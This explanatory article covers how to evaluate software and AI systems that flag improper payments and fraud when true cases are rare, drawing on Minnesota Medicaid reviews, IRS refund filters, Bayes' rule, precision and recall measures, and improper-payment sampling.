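# Evaluating AI systems that flag waste and fraud when true cases are rare

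## What do these systems flag, and what counts as a true case?

Governments and insurers pay a very large number of claims every day, for things such as clinic visits, patient transport and family benefits, and can examine only a few closely. Most claimants are honest, and most of the amounts are right. To find the exceptions, agencies use software that picks out claims, payments, contracts or companies to examine. The software may use fixed rules, a statistical model or, more recently, a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text). Its output is a flag, which means that someone should review the case, not that anything was found to be wrong.

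Evaluating such a system requires comparing its flags with the truth. This is hard because a flagged claim goes through several stages, and the people at each one reach a different kind of verdict.

### One claim, from submission to verdict

Minnesota's checks on Medicaid claims are a good example because the state has published so much about them. Medicaid is the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes; the states run it and share the cost with the federal government. In October 2025 Minnesota's governor ordered extra scrutiny of 14 Medicaid services that the state considered high-risk, including autism therapy, rides to medical appointments and overnight supervision. The state hired Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, to analyze claims for these services before they were paid, which is known as prepayment review.

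According to the Minnesota Department of Human Services' *Preventing Improper Medicaid Payments* (2025), when a transport company bills for a ride, the state's software first runs more than 700 automated checks, on things like prior authorization, service limits and whether the company and the patient are eligible. Optum then analyzes the claims in that two-week payment cycle and tells the department which ones need another look. Connolly (2026), a deputy commissioner at the department, told state legislators that Optum's analysis takes about five days, and that department staff then review the flagged claims one by one, which takes about five more.

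If the reviewer sees no problem, the department releases the payment. Otherwise, staff may ask the company for case notes or other records, or contact the patient to check whether the ride took place, and the department can hold the payment for up to 90 days. Only the department, not Optum, can deny a claim. If staff see signs of fraud, the department refuses payment and refers the company to its Office of Inspector General, which investigates.

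A company whose claim the department has denied can usually appeal. If the inspector general finds a credible allegation of fraud, the office can stop all payments to the company and refer the case to law enforcement, and a court may eventually convict or acquit the owner. If the money went out before anyone noticed a problem, the agency has to demand it back, a practice American auditors call "pay and chase".

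### What does the flagging

The simplest systems compare one set of records with another. Thomas (2026), chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), described one such match to Congress in *Fraud and Improper Payments*. GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, compared recipients of a federal tax credit for health insurance with the government's death records. It found more than 58,000 dead recipients, about 0.4 percent of the total for 2023. In 7,000 of those cases, the recorded death came before the person enrolled. The other 51,000 or so may have been entitled to the credit until they died.

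A fixed rule tests a claim against a condition, such as a maximum number of rides per month. The Small Business Administration ran its early pandemic loans through a rules-based tool that used no AI and identified $4.7 billion in loans made to ineligible recipients or for unauthorized purposes.

Engineers fit a supervised model to past cases that people have labeled, for example as proper or improper. The model scores each new claim by how closely it resembles the bad ones, and the agency flags everything above some cutoff. The Small Business Administration also used machine learning to clear cases. From November 2020, its contractor's tool rated loan-forgiveness applications for fraud risk and cleared batches of low-risk loans that automated screening had flagged. A model's scores depend on what its labels record. If they record which claims reviewers denied, the model predicts denials and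 reproduces the reviewers' mistakes. Thomas warned that if false results become too numerous, an agency could spend more time finding the AI's mistakes than it saves.

Anomaly detection needs no labels. The software searches for records that stand out, such as thousands of applications within a short period, many accounts that share the same personal details, or a bill that makes no sense given the distance and time. An unusual record is not proof of fraud, since a clinic with unusually sick patients will also stand out.

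Language models can analyze documents that the other methods mostly do not use, such as case notes, invoices and contracts. A reviewer might use one to compare a therapist's notes with the bill and flag any billed session that the notes do not mention. Thomas reported that private companies are exploring generative AI for anti-fraud work, while federal agencies face stricter limits on the data they can put into it.

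Real systems mix these types. Optum's *Phase 1 Summary Report* (2026) lists 192 analytics for Minnesota. Optum's analysts developed them from the state's policies, with help from an "AI Policy to SQL Engine", presumably a tool that turns written policy into database queries. So when a vendor calls a process "AI-enabled", as Optum does here, it may mean that AI helped write fairly ordinary rules, which then did much of the flagging.

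### Fraud, error, waste and improper payment

Under the legal definitions in Thomas's testimony, fraud is obtaining something of value through willful misrepresentation, and only a court or another adjudicating body can establish it. GAO's *Improper Payments and Fraud*, published in December 2023, also counts a false statement as willful if the person made it in deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of whether it was true.

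An improper payment is one that the government should not have made, or made in the wrong amount, under the laws, contracts and rules that apply to it. The reason does not matter. Examples include paying an ineligible person, paying twice for the same ride, paying for a ride that never happened, and paying too little. Agency officials can decide that a payment was improper without going to court.

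When an agency reviews payments for its official estimate of improper payments and cannot tell whether one was proper because documents are missing or insufficient, the law requires it to include that payment in the improper total. The total can therefore include payments to a therapist who treated a child but lost the notes, as well as payments to one who invented the child. Paperwork can also be decisive in other procedures. In November 2026 the federal Medicaid agency disallowed 78 of the 330 Minnesota claims it had reviewed. The Minnesota Department of Human Services' *Corrective Action Plan (CAP) Timeline* (2026) attributes this to problems with signatures, signoffs, dates, addresses and other supporting documents.

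In everyday use, an error is an unintentional mistake, such as a clerk's typo or a misread rule. It makes a payment improper but not fraudulent. Even a payment in the correct amount can be improper if the agency skipped a step that the statute requires. GAO's *Combating Fraud* (2026) describes waste as careless, extravagant or purposeless spending, which can be legal and on which experts often disagree.

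Fraud and improper payments overlap only partly. Every fraudulent payment is improper, but many improper payments involve no fraud, and some fraud, such as lying to get a passport, involves no payment. GAO therefore warns against using a program's improper-payment estimate to measure its fraud.

### Where to count a true case

To score the system that flagged the transport company, an evaluator needs a reference standard, meaning a procedure whose result is treated as the truth. Each stage the claim goes through could provide one.

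The simplest option is to count every flag as a true case. This measure is useless because it can never show that the system was wrong, though it can produce impressive totals. Optum's first set of prepayment findings, from December 2025, covered 6,453 claim lines (a line is a single item on a claim), but the state had already marked 1,642 of them for denial and suspended another 1,509, so only 3,302 were on their way to payment. A flag also needs grounds that someone can check. In October 2026 the Minnesota department complained that federal officials were calling 870 of its providers high-risk, citing machine learning and AI, but refusing to share their criteria or evidence.

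Counting denials after human review is better. The Minnesota Reformer (2026), a news outlet, reported that Optum and the state were processing about 100,000 claims every two weeks. Reviewers denied more than 70 in the first cycle, none of them for fraud. The system had therefore found true cases if billing mistakes count, but none yet if only fraud counts. Dividing the 70 by Optum's 6,453 doesn't give a success rate, because the 70 are whole claims and the 6,453 are lines. Some denials will also be overturned on appeal, so a careful evaluator waits until the appeals are over.

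Payment stops and referrals measure suspected fraud. Between January 2025 and May 2026, the Minnesota department stopped payments to 636 providers over credible allegations of fraud and made more than 300 referrals to law enforcement. The first number is about twice the second, so how much fraud the state appears to have depends on which one an official quotes. A court verdict is the only standard that fits the legal definition of fraud, but it also leaves out the most fraud, because investigators do not find every case and many never reach a judge. GAO said in 2023 that nobody is likely ever to know the full extent of fraud against the government.

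The amount of money flagged depends just as much on what counts as a true case. Optum reviewed $9.4 billion of past claims for the 14 services and found $52.3 million, about 0.6 percent, that clearly violated a written policy. It attributed another $1.7 billion, or 18 percent, to vague or missing policies. Open Minds' *Minnesota Medicaid Audit Flags $1 Billion In Potentially Improper Payments* reported that a later addendum put the flagged total at about $1.0 billion. None of these sums is a finding of fraud.

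What counts as a true case depends on what the flag does. If the flag holds up a payment, a true case is an improper payment, which a full check of the records can establish after any appeal. If it sends out an investigator, a true case is fraud. Verdicts take years, so the evaluator will probably have to rely on the investigators' own conclusions instead, and should say so.

### The two-by-two table

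Once the evaluator has picked a standard, every case falls into one of four categories. The invented figures here are for 1,000 claims, 100 of them improper.

| | Improper | Proper |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 80 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) |
| **Not flagged** | 20 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) |

The usual measures are all fractions of these numbers.

| Measure | In words | Here |
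|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of true cases that the system flags | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| Specificity | Share of honest cases that it leaves alone | 810 of 900, or 90% |
| False positive rate | Share of honest cases that it flags | 90 of 900, or 10% |
| Precision | Share of flags that are true cases | 80 of 170, or 47% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flags that are wrong | 90 of 170, or 53% |

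People often confuse the false positive rate with the false discovery rate. Both start from the same 90 wrong flags. The false positive rate divides them by all the honest claims, which gives 10 percent, and the false discovery rate divides them by all the flags, which gives 53 percent. A vendor who promises "10 percent false positives" could mean either, so a buyer should ask which.

Changing the standard for what counts as a true case moves claims between the table's columns but doesn't change which claims are flagged. If only 5 of the 80 improper claims turned out to be fraud, the system's 170 flags would have a precision of 3 percent for detecting fraud.

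### Minnesota's 2026 revalidation

A real check in Minnesota produced a gap of about that size. The federal Medicaid agency was threatening to withhold $2 billion from the state, and Minnesota agreed to re-screen every provider in 13 high-risk service areas by May 31. The check used no AI score, though data analysis had played some part in deciding which types of service were high-risk. According to the Minnesota Department of Human Services' *Minnesota Revalidate 2026 Overview* (2026), providers had to resubmit their ownership details, licenses, insurance and proof of qualified staff. Owners gave fingerprints for a background study, and inspectors made site visits.

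The Minnesota Department of Human Services' *Minnesota completes review of nearly 5,600 high-risk Medicaid providers* (2026) gives the state's own counts for 5,583 providers. Of these, 2,061 passed and 111 left the review because they no longer offered a high-risk service. The other 3,411 received disenrollment notices, and the state stopped their payments. Incomplete paperwork accounted for 2,491 of the notices, failed site visits for 916 and background studies for 4. The department referred 59 providers to its inspector general, for reasons such as undisclosed owners or licensed staff who did not work at the business.

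Many of the paperwork failures were probably minor. The department said that a misspelled name or a wrong license number could prevent verification. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Revalidation of 'High-Risk' Medicaid Providers* (2026) cites press reports that some providers lost their place because the agency had not reviewed their applications before the deadline. By October 30, the number of revalidated providers had risen to 3,896. More than half of those who had received notices were back in the program, 852 still had appeals open, and 709 were out of the program with no appeal left.

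The share of the 3,411 notices that were correct depends on what counts as a true case. If it is a provider that had not passed by May 31, all of them were correct. If it is a provider that is out for good, 21 percent were correct as of October 30, and that could rise to 46 percent if every open appeal fails. If it is a provider that the state thought worth referring to its inspector general, under 2 percent were correct. The state has given no figure for fraud established in court.

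According to the department, federal officials told a news conference that day that nearly one in three high-risk providers could no longer provide services, and called this evidence of widespread fraud. The department replied that revalidation is a screening process and that a provider can fail it without committing fraud, which is correct. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families had already argued that the 59 referrals from the same exercise did not remotely support the White House's talk of widespread fraud. That answers anyone who cites the 3,411, but it is weak evidence that fraud is rare, because a dishonest company can file perfect paperwork. By October the department had referred 379 providers of high-risk services for potential prosecution in 2026, more than six times the number that revalidation had sent to the inspector general by June.

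## Why can an accurate system be wrong about most of the cases it flags?

Most of a system's flags can be wrong because true cases are rare, even when everyone agrees on what counts as a true case. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000,000 claims, of which 5,000 (0.5 percent) are fraudulent. Its system flags 90 percent of the fraudulent claims (its sensitivity) and leaves 95 percent of the honest ones unflagged (its specificity). Most buyers would call that system accurate.

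| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 4,500 | 49,750 | 54,250 |
| **Not flagged** | 500 | 945,250 | 945,750 |
| **Total** | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 4,500 of the 54,250 flags are correct, so the precision is 8.3 percent. The system flags 90 percent of the 5,000 fraudulent claims and only 5 percent of the 995,000 honest ones. But honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones 199 to 1, so that 5 percent amounts to 49,750 false flags.

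The flags are still useful. Reviewers who open only the flagged claims read about 5 percent of all claims and see 90 percent of the fraudulent ones. One flagged claim in 12 is fraudulent, compared with about one in 1,900 of the rest. But "95 percent accurate" does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that a flagged person committed fraud.

### Bayes' rule for flags

Bayes' rule is a theorem about how evidence should change a probability. Here the starting probability is the base rate, b, and the evidence is the flag. Write s for the sensitivity and f for the false positive rate, which is one minus the specificity. Then b × s is the share of all claims that are fraudulent and flagged, and (1 − b) × f is the share that are honest and flagged. These two shares give the precision:

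precision = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

For the insurer, b × s is 0.005 × 0.90 = 0.0045, and (1 − b) × f is 0.995 × 0.05 = 0.04975. Dividing 0.0045 by the sum of these two products gives 0.083 again. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) uses the same formula to show that precision falls toward zero as cases become rarer, unless the false positive rate also falls.

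Changing one number at a time shows which ones matter most.

| Change to the example | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,500 | 49,750 | 8.3% |
| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 5,000 | 49,750 | 9.1% |
| Specificity rises to 99% | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% |
| Specificity rises to 99.9% | 4,500 | 995 | 82% |
| Base rate rises to 5% | 45,000 | 47,500 | 49% |

When fraud is rare, catching every fraudulent claim hardly increases the share of flags that are correct. Raising specificity from 95 to 99 percent helps more because it removes four-fifths of the false flags.

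The last row shows why the same product can do well for one buyer and badly for another. If an agency tries the system on a troubled sector where 5 percent of claims are fraudulent, about half of the flags will be correct. If it then extends the same software to all its claims, of which 0.5 percent are fraudulent, only one flag in 12 will be correct. Nobody knows the base rate in advance, so auditors estimate it from random samples. Measuring sensitivity also requires checking claims that the system did not flag.

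### What a second check adds

Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds. Before any flag, the odds that a claim is fraudulent are 5,000 to 995,000, or 1 to 199. A fraudulent claim has a 90 percent chance of being flagged and an honest one a 5 percent chance, so a flag is 18 times as likely on a fraudulent claim. This ratio, s ÷ f, is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds by it gives 18 to 199, so a flagged claim has an 18 in 217, or 8.3 percent, chance of being fraudulent.

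The starting odds depend on the claims and not on the system, so a buyer can work out how high a system's likelihood ratio has to be. For half the flags to be correct, the ratio has to be 199. A system with 90 percent sensitivity would then need a false positive rate of about 0.45 percent, less than a tenth of the insurer's.

Few systems will reach that on their own, so agencies add another check. Suppose that the system analyzes billing patterns and that staff then phone the patients on all 54,250 flagged claims to ask whether the service took place. Suppose also that the calls have the same error rates as the system and that the two make unrelated mistakes. The likelihood ratios then multiply to 324, and the odds of fraud among claims flagged by both checks become 324 to 199. Precision rises from 8.3 to 62 percent. After the calls, 4,050 fraudulent claims and about 2,490 honest ones remain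 flagged. However, the insurer now misses 950 fraudulent claims instead of 500.

The multiplication works only if the checks are independent, meaning that an honest claim the system wrongly flagged is no more likely than any other honest claim to fail the phone call. Checks that use the same data are not independent. If one model flags an honest clinic because its patients are unusually sick, another model trained on the same billing records will probably flag it too.

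Suppose the insurer replaces the phone calls with such a model, which flags 95 percent of the fraudulent claims it receives but also 60 percent of the honest ones that the system wrongly flagged. The model therefore flags 4,275 fraudulent claims and 29,850 honest ones, and precision is only 12.5 percent. The likelihood ratio of the extra check falls from 18 to about 1.6. Asking the same language model to read the same documents twice would probably add about as little. An insurer should therefore measure the error rates of any follow-up check on claims that the system has flagged, not on claims in general.

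Extra checks can also lower precision. If the insurer flags a claim when either of two independent checks marks it as suspicious, it catches 99 percent of the fraud but wrongly flags almost 10 percent of honest claims, and precision drops to 4.9 percent.

### Scores that hide the false flags

Accuracy, the share of all claims that a system classifies correctly, is a poor measure when fraud is rare. The insurer's system classifies 949,750 claims correctly, or 95 percent. A system that flagged no claims would classify 995,000 correctly, or 99.5 percent, but would catch no fraud.

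*Impact of the composition of feature extraction and class sampling* (Kumari, Sonbhadra and colleagues, 2022) tested four models on prescribing data from Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for people over 65. It labeled a record fraudulent if the prescriber was on a federal list of excluded providers, which was true of 0.055 percent of the records. Without special preparation of the data, none of the models found any fraud, yet three were 99.95 percent accurate. The paper warns that accuracy is misleading here.

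Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is only 50 percent for a system that flags nobody. But it is 92.5 percent for the insurer's system, despite the 49,750 false flags. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which is about software that helps doctors spot early cancer in the esophagus, warns that a low false positive rate can still produce an unmanageable number of false alarms.

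Many papers instead report the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots a model's sensitivity against its false positive rate at each cutoff an agency could apply to its scores. The area equals the chance that the model scores a random fraudulent claim above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Neither axis of the ROC curve depends on how common fraud is, so the area under the curve doesn't either. The area is therefore useful for comparing a model's ranking ability across programs, but it can't predict how many flags will be wrong. For the insurer, false positive rates between 0 and 5 percent correspond to between 0 and 49,750 false flags. That range is a twentieth of the horizontal axis, so it can contribute at most 0.05 to the area. The rest comes from cutoffs with more false flags, up to 995,000, which no agency would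 choose.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) compares two groups of cases with the same score distributions. Half the cases are positive in one group and 5 percent in the other, but the ROC curve is the same for both. At a cutoff with 68 percent sensitivity and 96 percent specificity, precision, the share of flagged cases that are positive, is 94.4 percent in the first group and 47.2 percent in the second. If 0.5 percent of cases were fraud, precision at the same cutoff would be 7.9 percent by Bayes' rule. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) tested models on cases as rare as one in a million and found that the area under the ROC curve no longer separated good models from better ones.

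Precision does count false flags, but only at the mix of fraudulent and honest cases in the test set. The same goes for the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which is high only when both are. Developers often add or duplicate fraudulent cases in the training data, because a model that sees almost none may learn to ignore them. That is fine for training. When they test on a mix like that, they get figures that no agency will see in use. Here is the insurer's system, with the same sensitivity and specificity, on three test sets:

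| | 50% fraud | 5% fraud | 0.5% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 92.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| **Precision** | 94.7% | 48.6% | 8.3% |
| **F1** | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.15 |

Accuracy rises slightly from left to right while precision falls sharply. People often use F1 to choose the cutoff, but *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* found that the cutoffs that maximize F1 and balanced accuracy shifted a great deal as cases became rarer. A cutoff chosen on a balanced test set may therefore be wrong for the real claims.

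### Correcting precision from a balanced test set

A reader can often undo the balancing. In any test set, the odds that a flag is correct are the likelihood ratio times the odds of fraud in that set. The correction has three steps:

1. Convert the reported precision to odds, and divide by the odds of fraud in the test set. This gives the likelihood ratio.
2. Multiply by the odds of fraud among the real claims.
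3. Convert the result back to a percentage.

The insurer's vendor might advertise a precision of 94.7 percent, measured on a test set that is half fraud. At that precision, the odds that a flagged case is fraud are 18 to 1. The odds of fraud in the test set are 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 18. Multiplying the real odds of fraud, 1 to 199, by 18 gives 18 to 199, or a precision of 8.3 percent.

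Kumari and colleagues reported a precision of 94.4 percent, a sensitivity of 100 percent and an accuracy of 99.1 percent for the best model in the Medicare study, but this precision needs correcting for the real base rate of fraud. The three figures are consistent with one another only if about 15 percent of the test set was fraudulent, yet the paper puts fraud at 0.055 percent of the data and describes rebalancing only the training set. The figures match a test set of 85 fraudulent and 500 honest records, with 5 honest records wrongly flagged. The model would then be 100 times as likely to flag a fraudulent record as an honest one, and at the real base rate its precision would be about 5 percent.

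The paper's winning method, which had a precision of 94 percent, used a neural network to compress the data before a decision-tree model classified it. Without the compression, the same kind of model had a precision of only 6.9 percent, but its figures are consistent with a test set where fraud was about as rare as in reality. Most of the difference in precision therefore seems to come from the test sets. The compressed version may still be better, since it caught all the fraud in its test while the other caught 81 percent, but the two test sets had different proportions of fraud, so the paper's comparison can't show whether it is.

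*Detecting Fraudulent Accounts on Blockchain* (Ostapowicz and Żbikowski, 2019) combined 2,200 accounts that users had reported for fraud on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum with 349,999 accounts drawn at random from about 65.6 million. Because fraud was over-represented in this data, Ostapowicz and Żbikowski said they could not rely on precision, the share of flagged accounts that are fraudulent, and used the false positive rate to estimate the cost of false alarms. Their strictest model flagged 102 reported accounts and 17 others in the test set, an apparent precision of 86 percent. Run on the whole network, it would flag roughly 520 reported accounts and 15,900 others, a precision of about 3 percent. Some of those others could be frauds that nobody had reported, so the true figure might be higher.

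The correction assumes that the fraudulent and honest cases in the test set are typical. If the fraudulent ones are those that investigators found easy to catch, the measured sensitivity is too high, and the correction can't fix that. A model's scores also need adjusting when fraud is rarer in practice than in its training data. If a model trained on data that is half fraud gives a claim a 90 percent probability of fraud, the odds are 9 to 1 in that mix. Among the insurer's claims, where 1 in 200 is fraudulent, the odds are 9 to 199, so the probability is about 4 percent.

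### What to measure instead

The precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity (recall) at every cutoff, using data with a realistic share of fraud. The usual summary is average precision, roughly the area under the curve. A random ranking scores about the base rate rather than 0.5, so readers need the base rate to interpret the score. In the two groups of *Model validation in machine learning*, average precision was 0.918 when half the cases were positive and 0.463 when 5 percent were. *CODE-II* (2025), a large collection of heart recordings for training AI, gives the example of a condition with a 5 percent base rate, where a score of 0.60 is 12 times what chance would give.

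Researchers disagree about whether to prefer the precision-recall area to the ROC area. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which proposes a method for detecting rare cases, calls the precision-recall area more informative when cases are very rare. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* cites recent analysis finding that neither is always better, and adds that neither measures the workload from false alarms. That workload matters more for an agency with a fixed number of reviewers. Both areas average over cutoffs that the agency will never use.

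An agency that can review only a limited number of cases should look at precision at k, which is the share of true cases among the k claims with the highest scores, where k is the number its staff can review. Suppose an insurer receives 5,000 fraudulent claims and its staff can review 2,000 claims. If 700 of the claims they review are fraudulent, precision at 2,000 is 35 percent, and they have found 14 percent of all the fraudulent claims. The choice of k limits both figures. A team that reviews 2,000 claims can find at most 40 percent of the 5,000 frauds, and a team that reviews 10,000 can have a precision of at most 50 percent.

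On a standard credit card data set with 0.17 percent fraud, *VAE-Inf* sets k to flag exactly the top 0.17 percent of transactions. The number of flags then equals the number of frauds, so precision and sensitivity must be equal. This is a fair way to compare methods in a laboratory, but an agency can't use this method without knowing how much fraud it has.

Lift, which is precision divided by the base rate, measures how much better the flags are than choosing cases at random. The insurer's system has a lift of 16.6 (8.3 percent divided by 0.5 percent), and the 2,000 top claims in the example have a lift of 70. Precision can be low even when lift is large, so a vendor who quotes one should also give the other.

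In *Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance*, Óskarsdóttir, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) linked car insurance claims through the people, garages and brokers involved, and used the links to predict fraud. Their best model had a ROC area of 0.792, but its precision-recall area was 0.081, about 4.5 times the 1.8 percent base rate. The tenth of claims with the highest scores had a lift of 3.8, so about 7 percent of them were known frauds.

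Even that 7 percent is too high for the insurer's claims as a whole. The researchers combined the claims that the insurer had investigated with a sample of about 20,000 others, which made fraud more common in their data than in a normal year, when under half a percent of all claims were labeled as fraud. With the same lift, precision in the top tenth would be under 2 percent. But the insurer had formally investigated fewer than one claim in 100, and the researchers counted the rest as honest when they scored the model, so some of the apparent false flags may have been undetected frauds.

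All of these figures need confidence intervals because true cases are rare and the counts are small. If reviewers check a random 200 of the insurer's flags and find 17 frauds, the measured precision is 8.5 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 13 percent. Checking 2,000 flags and finding 170 frauds narrows the interval to between 7 and 10 percent.

Showing that a system has very high specificity takes an especially large test. Suppose a vendor tests 1,000 honest claims and the system flags none of them. The true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, the insurer would get about 3,000 false flags, and precision would be 60 percent instead of 100. The Medicare model's false positive rate is also uncertain, because it is based on only 5 false flags among 500 honest records. Its corrected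 precision of 5 percent could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 14 percent.

### The IRS refund filters

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, checks returns before it pays refunds and holds those its filters select. It is one of the few agencies with a published record of how often such flags are wrong. *IRS Fraud Detection*, by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS that helps taxpayers, describes two programs. One looks for identity theft, in which a thief files a return in someone else's name to collect the refund. The other looks for other types of refund fraud, such as invented wages, and compares the return with what employers reported. Some filters are fixed rules and others are models.

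The Taxpayer Advocate Service publishes a "false positive rate" for both programs, but statisticians would call it the false discovery rate. It is the number of legitimate returns selected divided by the number of all returns selected, according to the second part of the service's *IRS Fraud Detection*. The IRS avoids the confusion by calling the same measure the "False Detection Rate," according to its replies in the service's *False Positive Rates*.

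According to the latest figures, in the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's audit *IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity Theft* (May 2026), 52 percent of the returns that the identity theft filters selected in 2024 were legitimate. Bloomberg Law's *Refund Delays Continue to Be Big Problem for IRS, Advocate Says* (2020) gives a figure for the other program for the 2019 season.

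| Period | Program | Legitimate share of selected returns | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to mid-October 2018 | Other refund fraud | 81% | Taxpayer Advocate Service |
| January to mid-October 2018 | Identity theft | 63% | Taxpayer Advocate Service |
| 2019 season | Other refund fraud | 71% | Bloomberg Law |
| 2018–2022 average | Identity theft | 59% | Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration |
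| 2023 | Identity theft | 55% | Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration |
| 2024 | Identity theft | 52% | Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration |

The audit also makes it possible to estimate the false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate returns that the filters flagged. In 2024 the identity theft filters selected 2.4 million legitimate returns, which the inspector general puts at 1.4 percent of the 163.5 million returns filed. Dividing by only the legitimate returns, as the definition requires, would hardly change the answer. The filters therefore left alone more than 98 percent of legitimate returns, yet 52 percent of the returns they stopped were legitimate. Both percentages count the same 2.4 million returns, first as a share of all returns filed and then as a share of the returns stopped.

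The other 48 percent of the selected returns were not necessarily identity theft. By late December 2024, the IRS had confirmed identity theft in 185,000 of the 4.4 million returns selected that year, or about 4 percent. The precision of the filters was therefore between about 4 and 48 percent. The range is wide because the IRS often relies on taxpayers to prove who they are. If it can't verify a return from its own records, it sends a letter and holds the refund until the taxpayer responds. Some of those who never respond are thieves, and others are honest people who missed the letter or couldn't complete the process.

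The Taxpayer Advocate Service pointed out after the 2018 season that the IRS can't tell these groups apart without further research. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Objectives Report to Congress* (2026) found that only 19 percent of the 2.4 million calls to the identity verification line in the 2026 season reached an employee. The share of wrong flags is therefore probably at least 52 percent.

The IRS has improved its filters, but the trend in its published error rate may also reflect how it counts selected returns. Each week, it releases some of these returns without verifying the taxpayer's identity, after further analysis finds a low risk of identity theft. It released almost 634,000 this way from 2023 to 2025. If the IRS drops them from its count of selections, the error rate could fall without any change in the filters.

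The Taxpayer Advocate Service objected to another IRS measure on similar grounds. In its example of 100 selected returns, 80 are legitimate, and the IRS clears 20 of those within two weeks. The IRS divides the remaining 60 legitimate returns by the original 100 and reports an "operational performance rate" of 60 percent. But only 80 returns are still on hold after two weeks, and 75 percent of those are legitimate. The IRS later agreed to track a measure like the 75 percent figure.

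There is no official target for the share of flagged cases that turn out to be legitimate. The IRS once set a goal of nearly 50 percent for its identity theft filters. The Taxpayer Advocate Service said this goal "lacks ambition", although its own review of fraud detection elsewhere had found that about 50 percent was generally accepted. The IRS has since refused to set any target, arguing that it has to weigh lost revenue against the burden on taxpayers and adapt to changing schemes.

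Wrong flags can come from slow data checks and poorly designed rules as well as from the rarity of fraud. In 2018 a new IRS filter selected about 303,000 returns claiming tax credits for low-income workers and families because no wage information had arrived by February 15. The IRS was checking for new wage records only once a week, and its staff had to enter records by hand before they could release the refunds. The filters also selected some returns with a mismatch that, once corrected, would have left the refund unchanged or made it larger. Daily checks and a rule to ignore these mismatches would have raised specificity without letting more fraud through.

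The number of flags is growing again. The IRS held 2.6 million returns for suspected identity theft in the 2026 season, up from just over 2.1 million in the 2025 season (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2025). It held another 896,000 in 2026 for other suspected fraud. The latest error rate is for 2024, so it is too early to know whether the increase comes from more fraud or from wider filters.

Widening a filter can lower the share of its flags that are correct. In 2024, the IRS stopped excluding returns with a certain feature, which the inspector general redacted, from some of its identity theft filters. Selections of such returns rose from 78,000 to 263,000, and the legitimate share rose from 22 to 50 percent. The IRS therefore stopped about 114,000 more legitimate returns and about 71,000 more that it had not found to be legitimate. At most 38 percent of the additional flags were correct, compared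 with at most 50 percent of all 263,000.

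## How do auditors estimate how much money is paid improperly?

Auditors pick payments at random, check each one thoroughly and scale up the results. US federal agencies have published estimates of this kind for more than 20 years. An agency needs the base rate of improper payments to know how many of its flags will be wrong, but it can't learn that rate from the flags because the system selects claims that look suspicious.

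### From a sample to a total

Auditors first define the universe, the list of all payments the estimate will cover, such as every claim a program paid in one year. They draw a sample from this list, so the estimate can't reflect payments missing from it.

Auditors then usually divide the universe of payments into groups called strata, often by size or type of payment, and draw a random sample from each. A reviewer gets the records behind each sampled payment, compares them with the program's rules and writes down how many dollars were wrong. Finally, the auditors weight the results. If they sampled one in 3,000 small claims, each small claim in the sample represents 3,000 claims.

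Here is an invented program that paid one million claims, worth $200 million.

| | Small claims | Large claims |
|---|---|---|
| **Claims in the universe** | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| **Amount of each claim** | $100 | $1,100 |
| **Claims sampled** | 300 | 300 |
| **Improper claims found** | 12 | 30 |
| **Improper dollars found** | $1,200 | $33,000 |
| **Claims each one represents** | 3,000 | 333 |
| **Estimated improper dollars** | $3.6 million | $11.0 million |

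The estimated total is $14.6 million, or 7.3 percent of spending. The estimate is weighted because large claims make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the universe. Without weighting, dividing the improper dollars in the sample by all the dollars in the sample would give 9.5 percent.

Another random sample would have given a slightly different total, so the auditors also calculate a confidence interval. For each stratum, the standard error of the estimate is

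standard error = N × s ÷ √n

where N is the number of claims in the stratum, n is the number sampled and s is the standard deviation of the improper amount per claim, counting correct claims as $0. The value of s is about $20 for the small claims and $330 for the large ones, so the standard errors are about $1.0 million and $1.9 million. Squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root gives $2.2 million for the whole program. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about $10.4 million to $18.8 million.

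If the auditors had drawn 600 claims from the whole list without strata, only about 60 would have been large, and the interval would have been more than twice as wide. A sample of 600 would be about as precise, in percentage terms, for a program with ten million claims, because the total number of claims hardly affects precision.

The confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty from checking a random sample instead of every payment. It doesn't account for reviewers who misread the rules, false records, or payments missing from the list the sample was drawn from.

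### What federal law requires

The Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019 sets which federal programs need an estimate of improper payments. According to GAO's *Payment Integrity* (2026), an agency must assess the risk of improper payments at least once every three years in each program that spends more than $10 million a year. If improper payments are likely to exceed $100 million, or to exceed both $10 million and 1.5 percent of the program's spending, the agency must publish an estimate, along with a plan and a target for reducing them. Each agency's inspector general checks compliance every year, and an agency fails if any program's estimated improper payment rate is 10 percent or more.

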